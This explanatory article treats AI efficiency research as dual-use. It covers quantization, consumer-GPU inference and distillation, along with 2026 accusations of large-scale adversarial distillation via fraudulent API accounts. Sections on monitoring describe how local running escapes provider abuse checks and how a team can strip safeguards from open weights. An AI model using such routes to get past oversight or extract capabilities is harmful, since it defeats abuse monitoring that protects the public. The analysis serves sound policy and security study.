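# Efficiency research in AI as dual-use work, and its publication norms

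## What is efficiency research, and how could it be dual-use?

Efficiency research in artificial intelligence (AI) reduces the computation, memory or money needed to train or run a model at a given level of performance. Companies use the results to cut their services' costs and electricity use, and other people use them to run models on machines they already own. Dual-use research is research done for good ends that could also help someone cause serious harm. The term usually comes up in biology and chemistry, where knowledge that helps to treat a disease may also help to spread one. Some researchers argue that making models smaller and cheaper raises a similar problem, because no company can see what people ask a model running on a private laptop.

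### Models, weights and efficiency

Current AI models consist largely of numbers called weights, often billions of them, which a developer sets by training the model on many examples. Anyone who has the weights can run the model. Running a trained model to get answers is called inference. A developer trains a model roughly once, while users run it continually. *Efficient AI*, a primer from the AI company Cohere (Peppin, Üstün and colleagues, 2025), cites an estimate that inference on a heavily used model takes only a few weeks to use more energy than training did.

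The developer of a closed model keeps the weights on its own servers and gives customers access through an API (application programming interface), which takes requests from a customer's software and sends back answers. The developer of an open-weight model puts the weights online for anyone to download. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review with contributions from over 100 experts, lists GPT-5 and Claude 4 as closed and Llama 4 and DeepSeek R1 as open-weight. People often call open-weight models "open source", but the term is loose because most of their developers don't release the training code and data.

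Three families of efficiency technique matter most for misuse. Quantization stores a model's weights with fewer bits, so the model needs less memory. Distillation trains a smaller or weaker model on the outputs of a stronger one. Inference optimization covers the many changes to software and model design that let a trained model run with less computation or on less powerful machines.

*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) models an AI system's performance as p = f_a(f_h(i)). Here i is the money spent, f_h(i) is the amount of computation it buys, which depends on hardware prices, and f_a is algorithmic efficiency, or how much performance the software gets out of a given amount of computation. Better methods raise f_a, which has two effects. The money needed to reach a given performance falls, so more people can afford it. The paper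 calls this the access effect, and most worries about misuse are about it. For example, training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard test, cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021, partly because of better methods and partly because of cheaper chips. The same spending also buys higher performance for everyone, including the richest laboratories, which the paper calls the performance effect. The formula concerns training, but cheaper inference has the same two effects.

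### Why people do this work

There are good, ordinary reasons to do efficiency research, and the most obvious is to reduce cost. In early 2023, OpenAI charged $120 for a million tokens (word fragments) of output from GPT-4. Puri (2026) estimates in *Small models, big threats* that the later GPT-4.1 performs about as well on many tests at roughly a fifteenth of the price.

Efficiency research can also save energy. Peppin and colleagues collect estimates that a thousand text answers take about 0.047 kilowatt-hours and a thousand generated images about 2.9. These amounts are tiny, but they add up over the number of requests a popular service handles. They consider fitting a model onto fewer chips one of the most effective ways to reduce the total.

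They also argue from fairness. Many researchers and organisations cannot afford to build their own computing infrastructure, and some cannot afford commercial API fees either, so the benefits of AI are concentrated in rich countries. Smaller models help, but compression tends to damage what a model has learned about rare patterns in its training data, and these often include the languages of the people whom cheaper models are supposed to reach.

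A hospital can also run a model on its own premises without sending patient records to an outside company, and a clinic without a reliable internet connection can use one offline. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), a joint document from the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, adds that defenders can adapt a model and run it on their own systems to look for vulnerabilities, without depending on a handful of closed providers.

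Some of these benefits carry more risk than others. A company that serves a closed model from its own data centre gets the full savings in cost and energy and can still monitor for abuse. Users get privacy and offline use by running the model without the provider, which also prevents the provider from monitoring for abuse.

### Where a model runs, and who can see it

When a model runs behind the developer's API, the developer can see each request and block it. OpenAI, for example, by default keeps logs for up to 30 days to detect abuse, and these may include both prompts and responses. For some approved customers, OpenAI retains neither prompts nor responses and its staff cannot review them, although automated checks still examine each interaction. OpenAI acknowledges in *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) that some serious misuse becomes visible only across several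 interactions, and it previews an automated system to look for such patterns. A "monitored" service is therefore one where at least software inspects the interactions, even if no person reads them.

The owner of a rented server can see who is paying and how hard the machine is working, but normally not the conversation. In *Governing Through the Cloud*, Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) think that billing records and basic hardware data are probably enough to tell training from inference and to measure how much computation a customer uses. Finer detail would require access to the customer's code and data. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023) points out that some cloud companies sell "confidential" computing, which makes it technically impossible for them to see that code and data. The oversight that Heim and colleagues propose is also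 aimed at customers with workloads costing tens of millions of dollars or more, far above the cost of renting a single graphics card for an afternoon.

When a model runs on the user's own machine, only the user can see how it is used. Some developers ask for contact details and a promise of good behaviour before a download. *Operationalizing NCII and CSAM Law in the Age of AI* (2026), a paper on the law of abusive sexual imagery, notes that this practice records who obtained a model but does not enforce anything afterwards.

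Many people use open-weight models through an API run by the developer or a hosting company, and that company can keep logs, as OpenAI does. Efficiency research makes it realistic for more people to run these models at home instead, where no such company can log their use.

### The argument in five links

Puri, a researcher at the American think tank RAND, makes the dual-use case most directly. He gathered test scores for over 5,000 downloadable language models and found that the model size needed to reach a given score had fallen about tenfold in a year. He then estimated the computing needs of a set of disinformation, phishing, voice-cloning and deepfake campaigns based on historical cases, and concluded that consumer-grade hardware could handle nearly all of them. Ansari (2026) argues in *Beyond Training* that current rules apply to the large computations that train models, so compressing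 models to run on consumer hardware moves capability away from where regulators had planned to look.

Spelled out, the argument is a chain:

1. Somebody publishes a method that makes models smaller or cheaper to run.
2. The weights of a capable model are available, or somebody can build an approximation of them.
3. With the method's help, the model fits on cheap hardware.
4. A user who would otherwise have relied on a monitored service runs the model privately instead.
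5. That user does harm that monitoring would have prevented.

Each of these can fail. Publishing a method may make no difference, because an equivalent is already public or another group would have found it within months. A compression method is also useless to someone who wants to misuse AI but has no capable model to compress. They would need to get the weights through a deliberate release, distillation or theft, and Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed public case of theft as of December 2025.

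The hardware link is weaker than it looks. Tse and colleagues observe that the largest open-weight models still take substantial computing power and expertise to run and adapt, and conclude that the risk at the frontier comes mainly from well-resourced actors. Puri studied models with fewer than 30 billion weights, which do fit on consumer machines. But he grants that nobody has fully proved such models good enough to carry out the campaigns he describes, and that developers may have tuned some of them to score well on tests without being very useful. These findings are compatible, since the best open models are more capable than the small ones but may not fit on consumer machines. The argument holds only if a model both fits and is good enough for the particular harm in question, and writing a phishing email takes much less capability than helping with a biological weapon.

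The literature mostly offers predictions about whether people will actually switch to open-weight models. Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model capability gains*, expect that as the gap between closed and open-weight models narrows, malicious users may turn to an open model, which would spare them from having to jailbreak a closed one. Puri expects account bans to have the same effect. Both predictions are plausible, but a fraudster whose account on a commercial service works well and never gets banned has little reason to switch.

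The last link requires a comparison with what would have happened otherwise. Monitoring catches only some misuse, so when a user leaves a monitored service, the only added risk comes from misuse the service would have caught. Policy writers call the general idea marginal risk, meaning the risk a release adds beyond what existing models and other technologies already pose. Tse and colleagues reason that an open model adds very little risk if it merely reproduces abilities that are cheap and easy to get elsewhere. They also warn that small additions can accumulate over many releases, each of which looked acceptable when it came out.

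The argument only has to hold for the few people who intend harm, so it is largely unaffected if most people keep using ordinary chatbots, as they probably will. Those few do not all need technical skill, because one competent team can strip the safeguards from a model and post the result for anybody to download.

### Publishing a method and releasing weights

Debates about openness in AI often conflate publishing a method with releasing model weights, though different people usually make these two decisions. A published method may work on a wide range of models, including ones that nobody has trained yet, but it cannot answer questions or write malicious code on its own. Released weights are a finished model that anyone with the hardware can use immediately. Pilz and colleagues treat such releases as a separate route by which capabilities spread, since they let other people avoid the cost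 of training entirely.

Nobody can take either decision back. Hosting sites can delete a model, which stops casual users, but determined ones will find a copy, and a published idea is at least as hard to recall. Developers do have intermediate options before they release weights. Z.AI gave its GLM-5.3 model first to vetted security partners, then opened wider access and an API, and published the full weights only after it had finished its safety evaluations. (This is the company's own account, in the framework it wrote with Concordia AI.)

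The two decisions also affect each other. *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), from the US government telecommunications agency NTIA, lists quantization among the changes people can make to open weights without new data, and notes that such changes typically take far less skill and computing power than training a model from scratch. A developer who releases a large model therefore also releases, in effect, every smaller version that present and future compression methods can make of it. This is one reason Tse and colleagues want developers to test, before release, whether a model's safeguards survive quantization and distillation. Distillation makes the two decisions even harder to separate, because someone with a good method and an API account may be able to approximate a model whose weights were never released.

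*HCInfer* (2026), a system for running models on devices with limited resources, illustrates the distinction. The researchers said that a conference checklist question about safeguards for releasing models or data with a high risk of misuse did not apply to their work. They judged its effect on risk to be neutral because it leaves the capabilities of available models unchanged and only offers a more efficient way to use them on limited hardware. That is a fair answer about releasing a model. But the dual-use argument is about who can use existing capabilities, and the system is meant to let more people use them.

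## How do quantization and cheaper inference put large models on personal computers?

To run well on a home computer, a model has to fit in the machine's fast memory, and the machine has to read it quickly enough to produce text at a useful speed. Developers usually train models with 16-bit weights, which take two bytes each, so a model with 32 billion weights takes 64 GB. A top gaming graphics card such as Nvidia's RTX 5090 has 32 GB. The main way to make such a model fit is quantization, which stores the weights in fewer bits.

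### Rounding the weights

The simplest kind of quantization is rounding. A program divides the weights into small groups, often of 32 or 128, finds the smallest and largest weight in each group, and lays an evenly spaced grid between them. With b bits per weight the grid has 2^b points, which makes 16 points at 4 bits and only four at 2 bits. Sukthanker, Grazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond 4 bits*, write the standard procedure like this:

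- s = (max − min) / (2^b − 1)
- z = round(−min / s)
- q = clip(round(x / s) + z, 0, 2^b − 1)
- x̂ = s(q − z)

Here x is the original weight, and the scale s is the spacing of the grid. The offset z makes zero fall exactly on a grid point, and "clip" keeps q inside the grid. The file holds one small integer q for each weight, plus one s and one z for the whole group. When the model runs, the computer uses x̂ in place of x.

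Suppose the weights in a group run from −0.7 to 0.8 and the grid has 4 bits. The spacing is 1.5/15 = 0.1, and zero maps to the integer z = 7. A weight of 0.23 becomes the integer 9, which converts back to 0.2, and no weight in the group changes by more than 0.05. If the largest weight were 6.8 instead, the spacing would grow to 0.5, and every weight between −0.25 and 0.25, including the 0.23, would convert back to zero. This one outlier would make the worst-case error five times larger for the other weights in the group.

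Quantizing weights in small groups limits the error an outlier causes, because the outlier only affects its own group. But each group has to store its own scale. A 16-bit scale for every 32 weights adds half a bit per weight, which is why a "4-bit" file often has about 4.5 bits per weight.

Outliers in a layer's inputs matter too. A layer multiplies its weights by numbers from the previous layer, and input channels with much larger values than the rest magnify any rounding error in the weights they multiply. *HADVQ* (Li, Davletshin and colleagues, 2026) scores each channel j as h_j‖w_j‖², where h_j is the channel's average squared input and ‖w_j‖² is the sum of the squares of the weights it multiplies. It keeps the top 1% of channels at 16 bits, which accounts for only 0.01 × 16 = 0.16 bits per weight overall.

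Another remedy is to multiply the weights by a rotation matrix before rounding and undo the rotation afterwards. The rotation spreads an outlier's size over many weights. Sukthanker and colleagues found that it lowered the kurtosis of the weights in the 8-billion-weight Llama-3.1 from 5.70 to 3.01. Kurtosis measures how common extreme values are, and a normal distribution has a kurtosis of 3.

### Rounding to protect the output

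Rounding every weight to its nearest grid point isn't actually the best choice, because what matters is the layer's output. GPTQ, which Frantar, Ashkboos and colleagues (2022), in *GPTQ*, introduced, looks for the quantized weights Ŵ that minimise

‖WX − ŴX‖²

where W is the layer's original weight matrix and X is a set of sample inputs. To get X, they ran 128 passages of web text through the model, each 2,048 tokens long.

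GPTQ works through the layer one column at a time. It rounds a column and then adjusts all the columns it has not yet rounded, so that they cancel as much of the new error as possible. For example, if two inputs usually rise and fall together and rounding has pushed the first one's weight up by 0.03, lowering the second one's weight slightly will leave the output almost unchanged. After rounding a weight w_q, the adjustment to the remaining weights in its row is

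δ = −(w_q − quant(w_q)) / [H⁻¹]_qq · (H⁻¹)_:,q

where H = 2XXᵀ records how strongly the inputs vary together.

This update rule came from an earlier method that chose the best rounding order separately for each row of the matrix and was far too slow for large models. Frantar and colleagues noticed that the order hardly matters in big layers, so they used the same order for every row. The rows could then share most of the computation, and quantizing a 175-billion-weight model took about four hours on one data-centre graphics processor (GPU).

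The GPTQ paper measured the results by perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better. OPT, a model with 175 billion weights, scored 8.34 at 16 bits per weight. At 4 bits, rounding each weight to the nearest available value raised this to 10.54, worse than an uncompressed model less than a tenth of the size, while GPTQ scored 8.37. At 3 bits, simple rounding scored above 7,000 and GPTQ scored 8.68. The 3-bit model ran on one 80 GB GPU, while the original needed five.

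### What survives at 4, 3 and 2 bits

Simple methods can already quantize models to 4 bits with little loss, so there isn't much left to improve. Sukthanker and colleagues compared three models with their 16-bit originals on seven question-answering tests, and with the best simple method the models lost between 1.3 and 2.3 percentage points. Two of the models lost more, 4.9 and 7.4 points, on tests where they had to write out mathematics or code.

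Most newer work therefore aims for 3 bits per weight or fewer. *GSQ* (Dadgarnia, Tabesh and colleagues, 2026) keeps an evenly spaced grid of values but uses training to choose each weight's point on it. The resulting models work with existing software for running models, and the method can improve quantized files that other people have already published.

*Right On Q* (Zheng, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) retrains the quantized model on its own answers. Earlier retraining methods used a fixed set of example texts. But a quantized model makes small mistakes as it writes, and after a few thousand tokens it is continuing from text unlike those examples. In the new method, the quantized model writes an answer, and the original model then supplies the target next-token probabilities at every step, including the steps that follow an error.

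At 2 bits, many methods replace the grid with a codebook. One of these matches each group of eight weights to the closest of 65,536 patterns in a table and stores that pattern's number, which takes 16 bits, or 2 bits per weight. For normally distributed weights, the best possible 2-bit grid has an error of 0.1175 times the variance, and the theoretical minimum for any method is 0.0625. On real Llama weights, Sukthanker and colleagues measured 0.118 for the best grid and 0.080 for an eight-weight codebook.

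| Bits | Model and tests | At 16 bits | Simpler method | Newer method | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Llama-3.1-8B, seven tests | 73.1 | 71.8 | – | Sukthanker and colleagues |
| 3 | Llama-3.1-70B, five tests | 79.0 | 77.0 | 78.0 | Dadgarnia and colleagues |
| 3 | Qwen3-8B, nine tests | 81.8 | 76.4 | 79.2 | Zheng and colleagues |
| 2 | Llama-3.1-70B, five tests | 79.0 | 57.4 | 75.6 | Dadgarnia and colleagues |
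| 2 | Llama-3.1-8B, seven tests | 73.1 | 29.0 | 65.1 | Sukthanker and colleagues |
| 2 | Qwen3-8B, nine tests | 81.8 | 2.9 | 70.7 | Zheng and colleagues |

The simpler method is GPTQ in the Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-70B rows, and rounding after a rotation in the Llama-3.1-8B rows. The score of 29.0 is about what random guessing would get on those tests.

These averages overstate how well 2-bit models perform. The Qwen3-8B model that averages 70.7 falls from 71.9 to 44.1 on AIME, a difficult mathematics competition. *ThinkBit* (2026) reports the same pattern in a larger model compressed to at most 2.6 bits per weight. Its score fell from 97.5 to 90.5 on MATH-500, a set of easier problems, and from 73.6 to 40.9 on AIME. Small errors have more chances to accumulate in long chains of reasoning. Below 2 bits, performance suffers even on easier tests. In *Differentiable Bit-Widths*, Kang and Ryu (2026)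 compressed an old 30-billion-weight Llama to 1.61 bits per weight, and its average on common-sense questions fell from 68.1 to 57.8.

Very low precision can also waste memory. In Zheng and colleagues' results, the weights of the 4-billion-weight Qwen3 at 3 bits take up less space than those of the 8-billion-weight version at 2 bits, yet the smaller model averages 76.3, well above the larger one. Someone with a small graphics card would do better with the smaller model. For most purposes, the useful range is still about 3 to 5 bits.

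The person who runs a model at home does none of this work. Sukthanker and colleagues estimate that retraining all of an 8-billion-weight model at low precision takes about 112 GB of memory, compared with 2 to 4 GB for quantizing it without retraining. But somebody only has to retrain the model once and upload the result. Most home users run llama.cpp, a free program for ordinary processors and graphics cards, or software built on it. *Which Quantization Should I Use?* (2026) describes llama.cpp's file format, GGUF, which packs quantized weights together with the information needed to load them. Volunteers and companies post GGUF versions of popular models in a range of sizes, so users can pick one that fits their computer.

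### A 32-billion-weight model on a gaming card

At 4.5 bits each, 32 billion weights take up 32 × 4.5 / 8 = 18 GB. Real files are close to this size. *Fewer Bits, More Tries* (2026) reports that a 32-billion-weight coding model shrank from 65.5 GB to 19.3 GB at 4 bits, while its scores on coding tests changed by −3.0 to +2.3 points.

The card also has to hold the conversation. For each token it has read or written, a model computes two lists of numbers in every layer, a key and a value, which later tokens refer back to. Software keeps these in a key-value cache because recomputing them for each new token would be very slow. If every layer keeps the whole conversation, the cache takes

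2 × layers × key-value heads × numbers per head × tokens × bytes per number

where the 2 counts keys and values, and a head is one of the parallel units that do the looking back. A typical model of this size has 64 layers with 8 key-value heads of 128 numbers each. At two bytes per number that is 262,144 bytes per token, so a conversation of 32,768 tokens (perhaps 25,000 English words) needs 8.6 GB. Weights and cache together take 26.6 GB, which leaves about 5 GB of a 32 GB card for everything else.

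Many newer models need a smaller cache because some of their layers attend only to a window of recent tokens. Qiu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *GGUF-Metadata Prediction of Single-Sequence llama.cpp Throughput Across Three Systems*, found that the simple formula overstated the cache size of two Gemma 4 models by a factor of 10.7 to 13.7.

In a conversation of 131,072 tokens, the full cache would take 34.4 GB, more than the card's entire memory, but storing it at 4 bits cuts that to 8.6 GB. *RATEQUANT* (Zuo, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) does this by giving more bits to the heads where errors do the most harm. For the 32-billion-weight Qwen3, perplexity was 7.50 with a 16-bit cache, 7.60 with 4 bits everywhere, and 7.52 with RATEQUANT's allocation. That loss is tiny, but the test passages were only 2,048 tokens long, and people would most want to use the method for long conversations.

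### How fast it runs

To produce one token, the computer reads essentially all of the weights once, plus the cache. The arithmetic on each weight is quick, so for a single conversation the limit is usually how fast the numbers arrive from memory:

tokens per second ≈ memory bandwidth / bytes read per token

*Inverting the Streaming-Diffusion Bottleneck* (2026) lists the RTX 4090's memory bandwidth at 1,008 GB per second and the newer RTX 5090's at 78% more, or about 1,790. Dividing 1,790 by the model's 18 GB gives a ceiling of 99 tokens per second at the start of a conversation. The ceiling falls to 67 when the 8.6 GB cache is full, which is still faster than people read. Quantization therefore both helps the model fit on the card and speeds up generation, because the card has less data to read for each token.

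The estimate is fairly accurate at 4 bits. Qiu and colleagues ran a 27-billion-weight Qwen model from a 17.6 GB file on a MacBook Pro whose memory bandwidth they measured at 380 GB per second. The formula predicts 21.6 tokens per second, and they got 20.5. The formula fails for very small files. It predicts 52 tokens per second for a 7.3 GB version of nearly the same model, but that version reached only 23.6, probably because unpacking such dense codes also takes time. On that machine, going from 4 bits to 2 saved a lot of space but very little time.

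A user can also get many more tokens per second from a card by running many requests at once, because each pass over the weights then serves all of them. In one test in *Private LLM Inference on Consumer Blackwell GPUs* (2026), an RTX 5090 produced 889 tokens per second across 16 simultaneous requests and 1,683 across 64. For someone generating thousands of short messages, such as product descriptions or spam, this total matters far more than the speed of any one request.

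### Models that still do not fit

Kimi-K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, has about a trillion weights. Its developer already distributes it in a 4-bit format, which Dadgarnia and colleagues count as 4.5 bits per weight. That comes to about 562 GB, or 18 gaming cards for the weights alone. They compressed most of it further, to 2.13 bits. The result would take roughly 266 GB, which is still nine cards, and its score on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, fell from 89.3 to 76.6. (Its coding score rose. They suspect that their sample data, mostly mathematics and code, explains part of the difference.)

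Like many of the largest models, Kimi-K2.5 is a mixture of experts. Such a model splits much of each layer into separate blocks, or experts, and uses only a few of them for each token. Kimi-K2.5 uses about 32 billion weights per token, so at 4.5 bits per weight the computer reads 18 GB for each token, the same as for the ordinary 32-billion-weight model above. But the computer needs access to all 562 GB, because the next token may use different experts.

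Qiu and colleagues build this into the speed formula by counting only the active share of the file:

bytes per token = file size × (active weights / total weights) + cache

On models not used to fit the predictor, this adjustment cut the average error from about 50% to between 13% and 36%, depending on the machine. On the same MacBook, a 35-billion-weight mixture-of-experts Qwen model with 3.5 billion active weights produced 81 tokens per second from a 22 GB file, four times the speed of the 27-billion-weight model, even though that model's file is smaller. The unadjusted formula would have predicted 172 tokens per second, so it is only a rough guide for mixture-of-experts models.

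Mixture-of-experts designs also make it practical to keep part of a model in the computer's ordinary memory, which is called offloading. Ordinary memory is cheaper and larger than a graphics card's, but much slower. A desktop PC might read 90 GB per second from it. If half of the 18 GB model is stored there, reading that half takes 100 milliseconds per token while the card reads its half in 5, and the speed drops from 99 tokens per second to fewer than 10.

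A mixture-of-experts model slows down much less. OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b has 117 billion weights in a 63 GB file, too big for any gaming card, but it uses only 5.7 billion of them per token, or about 3.1 GB. Even if the PC reads all of that from ordinary memory, it can generate at most 29 tokens per second. The real speed might be half that, which is still usable. A well-equipped PC with 64 GB of ordinary memory and a 32 GB card can therefore run a model with nearly four times as many weights as the example that fits on the card.

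The trillion-weight model is still impractical for most people. Reading 18 GB per token from the same ordinary memory would give 5 tokens per second, but few desktop PCs can hold the 562 GB of memory needed. Software can instead read weights from a solid-state drive as it needs them. At 7 GB per second, that takes about 2.6 seconds per token, or 43 minutes for a 1,000-token answer, though keeping the most frequently used experts in memory would shorten this. A patient user could run Kimi-K2.5 at home this way, but it would be poorly suited to work that needs many answers. A large workstation or a rented server would handle that work much better.

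### Fine-tuning on the same card

Running a model takes far less memory than training it. Fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on new examples, normally needs 12 bytes per weight: two for the weight itself, two for its gradient (the direction in which to change it) and eight for running averages that the training algorithm keeps. Fine-tuning a 32-billion-weight model at that rate takes 384 GB.

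Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, avoids most of this by freezing the original weight matrix W and training only two thin matrices, B and A. The layer then uses W + BA. If W has 5,120 rows and 5,120 columns, it contains 26 million weights. If B has 16 columns and A has 16 rows, together they contain 164,000 weights, or 0.6% as many.

QLoRA, which Dettmers and colleagues published in 2023, also stores the frozen W in 4 bits, so the model in the example takes 18 GB. The corrections have 0.6% as many weights as the model and, at 12 bytes each, take about another 2.3 GB. Training therefore needs about 20 GB instead of 384 GB, plus memory for intermediate results, which grow with the length of the training examples. With short examples, it fits on the same 32 GB card. The finished correction takes less than half a gigabyte, so people can share it separately from the model.

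### All of this starts from the weights

GPTQ minimises an objective that contains W, the original weight matrix, so it cannot be used without W. Codebooks, retraining on the model's own answers, offloading and QLoRA also require the original weights. By themselves, these techniques can therefore put only open-weight or stolen models on a personal computer.

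## How does distillation copy abilities out of a monitored service?

Distillation trains a new model (the student) on the outputs of a stronger one (the teacher), so it does not require the teacher's weights. Someone with only an API account can therefore copy some of a closed model's abilities into a model whose weights they hold.

Most distillation is routine. CNAS (2026), an American security think tank, gives the example of Black Forest Labs, which distilled its premium image generator into smaller open-weight versions. OpenAI offers its business customers tools for distillation. Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a brief from an industry body, distinguishes authorised from adversarial distillation. The training can be identical in both cases, but they differ in whether the developer of the original model agreed to it.

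### Learning from the teacher's probabilities

Before writing each token, a language model gives every token in its vocabulary a score, or logit, and converts the scores into probabilities. When Hinton, Vinyals and Dean popularised distillation in 2015, they softened these probabilities with a temperature T:

p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

Here z_i is the score of token i. Setting T = 1 gives the ordinary probabilities, and a higher T evens them out.

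Suppose the text so far is "The capital of Australia is" and the teacher scores Canberra 8, Sydney 5 and Melbourne 3. Leaving other tokens aside, the probabilities are about 95%, 5% and 0.6% at T = 1, and 57%, 27% and 16% at T = 4. An answer key would contain only "Canberra", but the softened probabilities also teach the student that Sydney is a more plausible mistake than Melbourne. At T = 1, that difference would barely affect training.

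Shi, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Knowledge Distillation Detection for Open-weights Models*, write the loss, the quantity that training tries to reduce, as

L = Σ [(1 − λ) · ℓ_hard(student(x), y) + λ · ℓ_soft(student(x), teacher(x))]

The hard term penalises the student for missing the correct answer y, the soft term penalises it for differing from the teacher, and λ sets the balance. The soft term is usually the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the softened distributions:

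ℓ_soft = T² · Σ_i p_i log(p_i / q_i)

where p is the teacher's distribution and q the student's, both at temperature T. It is zero when the two match. The factor T² is there because a higher temperature shrinks this term's effect on the weights by roughly that amount.

A language model writes long passages, so the trainer also has to choose whose passages to compare the two models on. The student can learn from text the teacher wrote, but then it never practises recovering from its own mistakes. Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Compression with Mixed-Policy Distillation*, give the loss for the alternative that Zheng and colleagues used on quantized models, where the student writes the text y and the teacher supplies the targets:

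L_on = E[Σ_i Div(π_s(· | x, y_<i) ‖ π_t(· | x, y_<i))]

Here π_s and π_t are the student's and teacher's next-token probabilities, given the question x and the text so far, and Div is a measure of difference such as KL divergence.

Yang and colleagues combined the two approaches. They had an 8-billion-weight Qwen3 model shorten the reasoning of a 1.7-billion-weight Qwen3 model, then trained the smaller model on the shortened version. After 200 training steps of eight questions each, the smaller model wrote up to 27.1% fewer tokens and scored higher on several tests. This is ordinary efficiency research and involved no closed model.

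All of these methods need the teacher's probability for every possible next token. A developer has these probabilities for its own models, and anyone can compute them for an open-weight model. Commercial APIs usually return only text, sometimes with the probabilities of the few most likely tokens.

### Learning from written answers

With text alone, the student trains on the teacher's answers as if they came from a textbook. The loss is

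L_text = −Σ_i log π_s(y_i | x, y_<i)

where the teacher wrote y. The penalty is large wherever the student gave a low probability to the token the teacher chose.

If the teacher samples its answers at T = 1, text-only distillation pushes the student toward the same target as the other form of distillation, because the average loss equals the KL divergence between teacher and student plus a constant. But each answer reveals only one token at each position, while the full distribution gives the probability of every alternative. In the Australian example, "Sydney" would appear in only about one in 20 answers. The trainer can make up for this with more examples or better-chosen ones. They can discard answers that fail a check, such as code that doesn't run, and choose prompts that exercise a particular skill.

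The teacher can also grade answers or produce tasks for reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and receives rewards for success. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes customers using the company's model Claude in both ways. A student trained on grades learns from the teacher's judgement without imitating its prose.

### What the 2025 demonstrations showed

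In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, a large reasoning model, along with smaller models it had distilled from R1. One of these was built on the 32-billion-weight version of Alibaba's Qwen2.5. At the end of that month, researchers at Stanford, the University of Washington and two other institutions released s1-32B, a model of the same size trained on very few examples of worked reasoning. At 4.5 bits per weight, either 32-billion-weight model fits on a gaming graphics card.

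The research group Epoch AI lists GPQA Diamond scores of 62% for DeepSeek's distilled model and 59.6% for s1-32B, compared with 47% for the same-sized Qwen2.5. The test has only 198 questions, so the gap between the two distilled models is small enough to be due to chance. Their gains of 15 and 13 points over Qwen2.5 are probably real.

These results don't show that the students improved at everything. On MMLU-Pro, which covers a wider range of subjects, DeepSeek's distilled model scored 74, only four points more than Qwen2.5. Epoch AI also warns that developers are more likely to tune small open models for specific benchmarks, so their scores may overstate their abilities.

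The few examples behind s1 cannot have contained much physics or chemistry, so its gain must have come mostly from learning to reason at length with knowledge the model already had. That suggests a limit on distillation from small samples, because a student that lacks the relevant facts will not learn them from a few worked solutions. It also means improvements can spread beyond the subjects in the examples. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reports from the company's own research that distillation can help a student reach dangerous biological or cyber capabilities even when the exchanges contain little about either subject.

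### The accusations of 2026

DeepSeek distilled its small models from its own large one, which is uncontroversial, but there are disputes about whether it and other Chinese companies trained their large models on the outputs of American ones. According to Just Security, a law and policy site, Microsoft researchers noticed as early as 2024 that people allegedly linked to DeepSeek were taking large volumes of data through OpenAI's API. The Deep View's *OpenAI, Google sound alarm on model cloning* (2026) reports that OpenAI sent US lawmakers a memo in February 2026 accusing DeepSeek of using distillation to "free-ride" on American models.

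Later that month, Anthropic publicly attributed more than 16 million exchanges, made through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, to three companies: over 13 million to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot and over 150,000 to DeepSeek. Its September report said that seven Chinese laboratories had run further campaigns, and gave counts for five. The daily averages below are these counts divided by the number of days.

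| Laboratory | Exchanges | Period in 2026 | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | over 151 million | May to July | 1.6 million |
| Moonshot | over 23 million | May to July | 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | over 12.1 million | 14 days in July | 860,000 |
| Z.AI | over 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | over 400,000 | 20 days in March and April | 20,000 |

The totals are hard to compare because the periods differ and an exchange is not the same as a training example. Anthropic says most of the exchanges it traced to Z.AI in one ten-day period were for cleaning up outputs Z.AI had already collected. The Alibaba figure has also risen. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims that China's Alibaba illicitly distilled its models* (2026) covers an earlier letter to senators, in which Anthropic counted 28.8 million exchanges between April and June. Either the traffic surged over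 the summer or Anthropic later traced more of it to Alibaba.

The US government has taken the companies' side. By July, according to Semafor's *OpenAI’s Brockman says distillation is a technical problem* (2026), Trump administration officials had threatened sanctions on Chinese companies. In a joint advisory on distillation in September, the National Security Agency, the cybersecurity agency CISA and the FBI accused the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of extracting billions of tokens, likely with the Chinese government's awareness.

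None of the three companies accused in February had responded publicly when TechInformed published *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation*. The Chinese government did reply to the advisory, through a commerce ministry spokesperson quoted by Chen and Li (2026) in *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*. The spokesperson called the allegations groundless, described distillation as a neutral technique that American companies also use, and threatened countermeasures if the US acted against Chinese firms. The spokesperson is right about distillation in general, but the American complaint is about fake accounts and broken terms of service.

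Anthropic can see its own traffic, so it is well placed to know that large coordinated campaigns took place. Tying them to particular companies is harder. Anthropic cites internet addresses, payment patterns and request metadata, some of which matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff, and says that other companies saw the same actors. This evidence is plausible, but Anthropic has described the records without publishing them. It also competes with the laboratories it accuses, and uses the campaigns to argue for tighter controls on chip exports.

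The weakest claim is that distillation was the "critical core" of the Chinese companies' development. The agencies infer this from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns, but heavy use of a teacher model doesn't show how good the student would have been without it. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) points out that the disclosures do not measure distillation's role across the Chinese industry.

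The advisory lists GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. Epoch AI dates those two models' releases to August 2025, more than six months after R1 came out. The agencies may have had later versions of R1 and V3 in mind, but the list cannot be accurate for the original R1.

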